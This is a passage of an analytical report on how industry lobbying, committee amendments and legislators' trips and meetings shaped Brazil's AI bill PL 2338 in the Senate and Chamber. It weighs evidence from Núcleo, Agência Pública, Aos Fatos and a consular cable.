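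The last round of amendments threatened that gain. On 2 December, Jesus (2024) proposed rewriting articles 62 to 64 so that they began by permitting developers to use protected works, and deleting article 65, which contained the duty to pay. Of the copyright amendments filed in those days, Gomes accepted one in full (number 191, by Senator Efraim Filho), accepted seven in part and rejected four. He said he wanted to balance the interests of the affected sectors without placing "undue restrictions" on authors' rights.

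Gomes did not say which words came from which amendment, so it is hard to tell who benefited from the late edits. But disclosure, the right to refuse and payment all survived, and the requests to remove the chapter or replace it with a general permission failed. A partly accepted amendment is therefore poor evidence that its author won, since Gomes could take a detail from it and reject its main purpose.

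Rogério told the committee that he agreed with paying creators but wanted the rule in copyright law instead. ABES and the associations that signed Brasscom's letter took the same position. Rogério offered to help pass a separate bill urgently, but did not insist on his amendment in committee. Rodrigues could point to artists' support for Gomes's text. He had read out names from a letter signed by the musicians Gilberto Gil, Caetano Veloso and Chico Buarque and the actor Fernanda Torres, among many others. Gomes gave special thanks to the artists who had joined the debate.

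### Systems that produce child sexual abuse material

The June draft banned AI systems that "make possible" the production or spread of child sexual abuse material, or make it easier to create. The December text bans systems "with the purpose" of doing so. Núcleo criticised this narrower wording.

Both versions would ban an app built and sold to turn photographs of children into sexual images. The June text would also have banned a general image generator whose weak safeguards let users easily produce such images. Under the December text, the authorities would have to show that producing them was the system's purpose, which its developer could plausibly deny.

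Read literally, the June wording could have banned image generators altogether, because almost any powerful one can produce illegal images if someone removes its safeguards. The Senate could have fixed this by requiring developers to take reasonable precautions. Instead, it made the ban depend on purpose, which left careless developers outside the ban along with careful ones.

Gomes presented the clause as an improvement, listing it first among the main changes on 5 December and saying that it expressly banned these systems. He did not mention that his June draft had already banned them in broader terms. On 28 November he had said that systems capable of facilitating abuse would count as high-risk whatever the intention of those responsible for them, but the ban he described a week later depended on intention.

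In November Gomes partly accepted Vieira's amendment 133 to widen the protection of children. In December he rejected it because article 13 already contained a ban. He did not attribute the words "with the purpose" to any senator, but he said he had considered three rejected amendments on risk categories, numbers 166 and 170 by Jesus and 186 by Lucas, when improving articles 13, 14 and 16. One of them may have influenced the clause, but his explanation is too general to establish that.

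### Protection of workers

Data Privacy Brasil based its complaint about the bill's treatment of workers on Brazil's constitution, which provides for their protection against automation. In the same note, it called the manoeuvres of powerful industry sectors extremely worrying. The bill's section on work mostly concerns guidelines for public policy. Under the June draft, a council of regulators and the labour ministry would write guidelines on reducing job losses, improving health and safety, and supporting collective bargaining.

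Gomes added a provision to promote training programmes, based on amendment 53 by Senator Fabiano Contarato. In December he rejected three more amendments on protecting workers, by Rogério, Humberto Costa and Carvalho. He said the text offered minimum guarantees and the executive was the right place to develop the debate further.

At the committee's final meeting, Costa said the bill lacked an explicit guarantee of workers' right to human review of decisions made by algorithms. He gave the example of people who work through apps and lose their access without knowing why. The bill already gives this right to people affected by high-risk systems, including those used to hire and manage workers. Costa's guarantee would not have depended on whether a company accepted that its system was high-risk.

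On 5 December, Gomes thanked CNI, the industry confederation, and said it had "indicated convergence" with the text and with recommendations. This shows that CNI was in contact with him and broadly content with the result, but not that it asked for any particular cut. In the same passage, Gomes also thanked Coalizão Direitos na Rede, which was campaigning for stronger rights.

### Who was behind the amendments

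The amendments on social media overlap markedly with the industry's requests. ABES dated its paper 2 December, the same day Rogério, Jesus and Lucas filed their proposals to take feeds off the high-risk list. But that was also the committee's deadline, so anyone hoping to influence the text had reason to act by then. The senators could have received wording from a company or association, adapted a public position paper, or reached the same view on their own.

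Gomes said in November that he had received more than 2,000 pages of contributions. He thanked dozens of organisations, including Brasscom and Conselho Digital, without linking any of them to a specific change. Rogério said that interested groups had appealed to both him and Gomes about copyright, but did not name the groups. The senator who files an amendment signs it, but does not have to disclose who else worked on the wording.

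## What journalists found about meetings, amendments and trips

Journalists have tried to find out who met the legislators, who paid for their trips and who wrote their amendments. There is no register of lobbyists, so they have relied on entry logs, travel records, social media posts and anonymous sources.

### Meetings during the Senate stage

Núcleo made the most direct claim about the amendments in an article that the Pulitzer Center also published as *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil’s AI Regulation* (2024). People who worked in the Senate or followed the CTIA told Núcleo it was "common knowledge" that technology companies were drafting amendments for senators. Núcleo did not name these people or identify an amendment that a company had written. Its sources may have seen such drafts or only repeated what everyone around them believed.

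Núcleo asked the Senate for the names of outsiders who visited on 3–5 December 2024, when the CTIA was finishing its work. The Senate's security department refused, saying that visitors' names are personal information under Brazil's data-protection law. The Chamber, which has not yet voted on the bill, answers similar requests. Journalists therefore know much more about visits there than about visits to the Senate, which rewrote the bill.

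The development ministry told Núcleo that CNI, the industry confederation, had taken its suggestions both to the ministry and directly to the Senate, but had not got everything it wanted. Rafael Zanatta of Data Privacy Brasil, which was campaigning on the other side, said CNI had significant influence on the bill.

Other meetings became known because the participants publicised them. In September 2024, two representatives of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a Washington association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, met Eduardo Gomes's staff. One called it a "fantastic meeting" on social media, according to Agência Pública's *How Big Tech’s “Invisible Hand” Reaches Latin American Regulators*. The other, Courtney Lang, had told a CTIA hearing a week earlier that the Senate should delete two articles on the rights of people who use AI. The final text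 still contains rights to an explanation and human review.

Agência Pública, an investigative news organisation, also used officials' published diaries to count at least 11 meetings between ITI and the federal executive in 2023 and 2024. When it asked for minutes or notes, the president's chief-of-staff office replied that ITI had raised "points of attention" about PL 2338. But the communications ministry said it had discussed telecoms infrastructure, and the telecoms regulator said it had discussed cybersecurity. A meeting with an association of AI companies may therefore have nothing to do with the AI bill.

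Ana Bialer criticised the high-risk list at the July 2024 hearing on behalf of Movimento Brasil Competitivo. She also attended six of ITI's meetings with Brazilian authorities as its consultant, and her law firm defends Meta in cases before the ANPD, the authority that would coordinate enforcement of the AI law. Senators weighing her testimony had good reason to want to know about these clients. Bialer told Agência Pública that she was a recognised specialist who often spoke at hearings, and that her firm had advised ITI for many years. She gave no further details, citing professional confidentiality.

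### The Washington trip and the identical amendments

In March 2024, Movimento Brasil Competitivo (MBC) and an allied group of legislators, the Frente Parlamentar pelo Brasil Competitivo (FPBC), took a delegation to Washington to discuss AI. In a briefing that Agência Pública put online in 2025, the two groups invited legislators, experts and officials to learn about the American approach and seek "international alignment" (MBC and FPBC, 2025).

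Martins (2025) reports in *Brazil's AI Law Faces Uncertain Future as Big Tech Warms to Trump* (Tech Policy Press) that the delegation included senators and the CTIA's vice-chair, and met executives from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The organisers' own account suggests closer contact. When Aos Fatos, a Brazilian fact-checking organisation, asked what representatives of the three companies had done on the trip, the organisers, the Frente Parlamentar pelo Brasil Competitivo, replied in *Respostas à reportagem sobre comitiva de IA da Frente Parlamentar* (2024) that technology companies had been part of the delegation, alongside firms from finance and other services.

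The organisers said they wanted to broaden a debate they considered too focused on the European model. They listed meetings at the White House, in both houses of Congress and with think tanks. Asked who paid, they said it was an official parliamentary mission and that the accounts were on Congress's transparency websites. Federal Senate travel records include one economy-class return ticket from São Paulo to Washington for 15–23 March, costing R$13,369.40. The organisers did not say who had paid for the company representatives or for any hospitality.

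Agência Pública used LinkedIn posts and at least three official travel reports to reconstruct a reception that ITI held for the legislators. Senator Marcos Pontes, who later led the case against Gomes's text, attended. The delegation also visited the Center for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank founded by companies and a law firm. CIPL's members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

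Agência Pública writes that Pontes had invited Lang to testify in the Senate "months earlier", but by its own dates Lang spoke in September, six months after the reception. The Senado Federal's notice for that hearing, on self-regulation, lists both Lang and Matthew Reisman of CIPL, so both organisations that had received the delegation in Washington addressed the committee. They might have been invited anyway, since both work on AI rules in many countries. Pontes did not answer Agência Pública's question about a possible conflict of interest.

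According to Martins, two senators who went on the trip later filed dozens of amendments to weaken the bill, some of them in identical language. The shared wording probably had a common source, which could have been a company, an association or the trip's organisers, but one senator's staff could also have shared a draft with the other's. Martins does not name the senators or quote the amendments, so readers cannot compare the amendments with industry papers or check what Gomes did with them. The trip may also have attracted senators who already wanted a lighter law.

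### Visits to the Chamber

Evidence about the Chamber is more systematic. For Aos Fatos' *How Big Tech Lobbying Shaped Brazilian Lawmakers’ Positions on AI Rules* (2026), reporters listed the government-relations staff at Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and requested records of their visits under Brazil's freedom-of-information law. They sorted the records by office, date and company, then compared them with what deputies said at hearings and elsewhere.

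Journalists found at least 83 visits by lobbyists between 20 May 2025, when the special committee on the AI bill began work, and October, or about four a week. The lobbyists went to the offices of 15 committee members, to party leaders' offices and to hearing rooms. A civil-society representative told Aos Fatos that groups like theirs could afford to go only once, at their own expense, while the companies "are there every week".

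Aos Fatos examined four deputies in detail.

| Deputy | Visit in 2025 | What Aos Fatos connected it with | Deputy's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adriana Ventura, committee vice-chair | OpenAI's chief economist, 30 September | She argued for fewer limits on AI in public security at a hearing that day | None before publication |
| Vitor Lippi | OpenAI's head of public policy for Latin America, 2 September | He argued for lenient rules at a hearing that day, warning that investment could move elsewhere | The meeting was at 5:30 p.m., after the hearing, and did not affect his position |
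| Jadyel Alencar | Three Google lobbyists, 10 June | He accepted suggestions from Google and Meta on a child-protection bill, and later proposed import tax relief for data centres | He talks to all sides, and his amendments do not serve Big Tech in particular |
| Luísa Canziani, committee chair | An IBM employee, 16 June | IBM asked at a September hearing for a looser risk classification | Her office receives everyone, and no meeting interfered with the committee's work |

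Lippi's reply shows a weakness in matching visits to speeches by date. If the meeting followed the hearing, it can't have caused what he said there, although OpenAI could have reached him earlier by other means. He also said he had studied AI policy for years. Alencar was rapporteur of the child-protection bill when Google visited, so the company had an obvious reason to see him that was unrelated to PL 2338.

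Ventura's other contact with OpenAI is more suggestive, because one of its lobbyists visited her office in July on the same day she filed a request to invite experts to the committee's hearings. Her list included the law professor Juliano Maranhão, who later told the committee he doubted whether AI training infringes copyright. But Aos Fatos does not report what she and the lobbyist discussed, or whether OpenAI suggested any of the names.

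Canziani had ties to the industry before the committee was formed. She used to lead the Digital Front, a group of legislators close to technology companies, and in a video she called a Google employee a "friend". Google and IBM are partners of the AI department that her father runs in the state of Paraná. She and Bialer also co-wrote a 2021 article in favour of AI rules friendlier to business, according to Agência Pública. Companies tend to visit legislators who already agree with them, so a match between visits and opinions does not show which came first. A comparison with committee members who received no visits would help, but Aos Fatos did not publish one.

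The number 83 is a minimum because visitors can move freely once inside the building, and Aos Fatos's list left out lobbyists employed by trade associations. People inside the companies told Scofield and Viana that some visits never enter the log and that lobbyists sometimes describe others vaguely to avoid attention (*How Big Tech Killed Brazil’s “Fake News Bill”*).

On 2 April 2025, about two weeks after the bill reached the Chamber, Meta executives met former president Jair Bolsonaro at the company's Brasília office. Scofield and Viana report that the executives explained their objections to several bills, including ones on AI, and that everyone present had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Sóstenes Cavalcante, who leads Bolsonaro's party in the Chamber, told the journalists that technology companies come to his party whenever a bill threatens their interests, and estimated that he had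 met their lobbyists at least ten times.

The "big tech caucus" that Leitão described in November 2026 would fit this account. Leitão says the caucus was identified by the federal government, which had sent Congress the competition bill that these deputies were resisting. Leitão also writes that the industry celebrates its victories at private parties in a Brasília mansion, but names no guests and gives no source, so this claim rests on the word of a well-connected columnist.

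### The visit to Silicon Valley

Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the bill's rapporteur, visited AI companies in California with Canziani and Ventura from 22 to 25 September 2025. The three had the most control over the bill in the Chamber. Brazil's consulate in San Francisco described the visit in a cable to the foreign ministry, *Comissão especial sobre IA. Visita ao vale do silício. Relato de reuniões* (Consbras São Francisco, 2025), which Intercept Brasil published. The cable is unusually good evidence because a consular official attended most of the programme and the consulate wrote it up within a week.

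The Free Market Parliamentary Front, another group of legislators, led the delegation, which also included a senator and officials from three states. They met Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and staff from Anthropic, Apple, Nvidia, xAI, Palantir and other companies. The discussions were less one-sided than the guest list might suggest:

- Apple raised no objection to PL 2338, and the consulate linked this to its decision not to develop general-purpose models. Its complaints concerned the bill on digital competition.
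- Nvidia argued that Brazil should store government data locally and keep control of it.
- Anthropic, when the legislators asked for its view, suggested that the law concentrate on areas that no existing agency supervises. It also favoured safeguards for the most advanced models and compulsory red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, before commercial release.
- Credo AI, which sells services to help companies comply with AI rules, described the market that regulation creates. The legislators found this meeting particularly useful for revising the bill.

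Anthropic's first suggestion resembles what Google had asked the Senate for, but compulsory testing would add to developers' duties. The consul-general, Ronaldo Costa Filho, commented that putting such safety requirements into Brazilian law would neither keep these companies out of the country nor harm local start-ups that build on their models. For this kind of rule, at least, his view contradicts the industry's general warning that regulation drives investment away.

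The cable is a summary by diplomats who wanted the visit to go well, and it contains almost nothing of what Altman said about regulation. Ribeiro's own report, which Aos Fatos read, records that OpenAI compared AI to electricity.

Accounts of who paid for the trip also differ. Canziani said on social media that the Chamber had not funded it, but did not say who had. Ribeiro called it an official mission. Canziani later told Aos Fatos that the Free Market front had organised the official mission and covered the travel costs. The statements are compatible if "official" referred to the trip's status and not its funding, but that leaves open where the front got the money.

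### Ribeiro's publicly funded trip and the data-centre tax breaks

On 27 November 2026, the news site ICL Notícias reported that Ribeiro had visited Google, Meta and Microsoft at public expense. The article, *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs* (Lourenço, 2026), places the trip within the previous 18 months, a period that includes September 2025.

The details of Ribeiro's trip don't match those of the Silicon Valley visit. Neither the consulate's cable nor Aos Fatos's list of companies includes Google, Meta or Microsoft, and Canziani said a parliamentary front had paid for the visit. Ribeiro may have made a separate trip, or he may have added his own meetings to the September programme and charged his costs to the Chamber. Until travel records show which happened, the two reports should not count as independent confirmations of one trip.

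Lourenço connects the visit with Ribeiro's other work. In February 2026, Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, made him rapporteur of a bill creating Redata, a special tax regime for data centres. The government originally estimated that the regime would cost R$7.2 billion in lost revenue between 2026 and 2028. ICL Notícias also reported, citing unnamed sources in the Chamber, that Ribeiro was helping to weaken the digital-competition bill. Humberto Ribeiro, director of the campaign group Sleeping Giants Brasil, said it was hard not to suspect that economic interests explained this combination.

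The tax breaks are the weaker part of that argument. President Lula's government proposed Redata to attract investment, and Motta chose Ribeiro as its rapporteur. A deputy could support cheaper data centres and still want strict rules for AI. But the role did give cloud companies another reason to stay in regular contact with Ribeiro while he was writing the Chamber's AI bill.

### The size of the lobby

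Núcleo's reporters counted 75 government-relations professionals working directly for 15 technology companies in Brazil, a figure first published in English in *How Big Tech Avoided Regulation in Brazil* (Spagnuolo, Dal Piva and colleagues, 2025). Two thirds had worked in government, Congress or regulatory agencies. Meta employed at least 19 and Google, including YouTube, 13. About half of the 75 had started their jobs between 2021 and 2023, when the Fake News Bill was the main fight, so companies probably did not hire most of them for the AI bill.

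The reporters found these people on LinkedIn by starting with known profiles and following the site's recommendations to similar ones. As Agência Pública's *The block party* (2025) explains, this method misses anyone who has no profile or does not list the job. The method also leaves out associations and law firms, which did much of the visible work on PL 2338.

SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that studies corporate power, gives a larger number in its article *Brazil*. It credits Agência Pública and CLIP, a Latin American centre for investigative journalism, with finding 1,850 lobbying meetings in Brazil between 2019 and 2025, or "one every two working days". But seven years have roughly 1,750 working days, so 1,850 meetings would be slightly more than one a day, not one every two.

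The method note that Agência Pública and CLIP published gives no total for Brazil. It describes a database of 2,977 "influence actions" across all the countries they studied, including meetings, event invitations, gifts, company statements and the hiring of former officials. For Brazil, the database also includes 904 visits by lobbyists to the Chamber whose purpose the journalists could not verify, and they left these out of some of their charts. Subtracting them from 1,850 leaves 946, which is close to SOMO's rate. This may account for the mismatch, though SOMO does not explain its calculation. Either way, 1,850 is not a reliable count of meetings, let alone meetings about AI.

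Google, Meta and Amazon told the consortium that, like many companies, they regularly talk to officials about policies that affect them. Microsoft had nothing to share. Google added that it reports its interactions transparently under local rules, according to CLIP's *Declaraciones enviadas por compañías tecnológicas a esta alianza periodística*. Brazil's rules do not require companies to report meetings with members of Congress.

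### From access to influence

Official logs, the cable and the organisers' own statements leave little doubt that technology companies had frequent access to the legislators handling PL 2338. The evidence that this access changed what the legislators did is mostly the timing and the similarity between their arguments and the companies'.

Reporters have found stronger evidence of lobbyists' involvement in other bills. Scofield and Viana examined the metadata of amendment files, which can identify who created a document. They found that Rebeca Mota, a lobbyist at the institute now called Conselho Digital, had written at least 12 suggested amendments to the Fake News Bill that various deputies then filed. According to SOMO, Intercept Brasil used the same technique on the child-protection bill and traced two amendments to a Meta lobbyist. Conselho Digital told Scofield and Viana that everyone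 has the right to take part in lawmaking and that elected legislators are responsible for judging what they receive.

These cases make it more plausible that companies also drafted amendments to the AI bill, especially since Conselho Digital worked on that bill too. But the journalists covering PL 2338 have not published metadata linking any of its amendments to a company or association.

CIPL, the think tank that received the Washington delegation, came closest to an admission of influence. In its activity report for 2024, it celebrated that Brazilian legislators had put several of its recommendations on AI regulation into their bill, according to Agência Pública. CIPL did not answer the journalists' questions. It has an interest in persuading its member companies that its work gets results, and senators could have taken the same ideas from European law or their own advisers.
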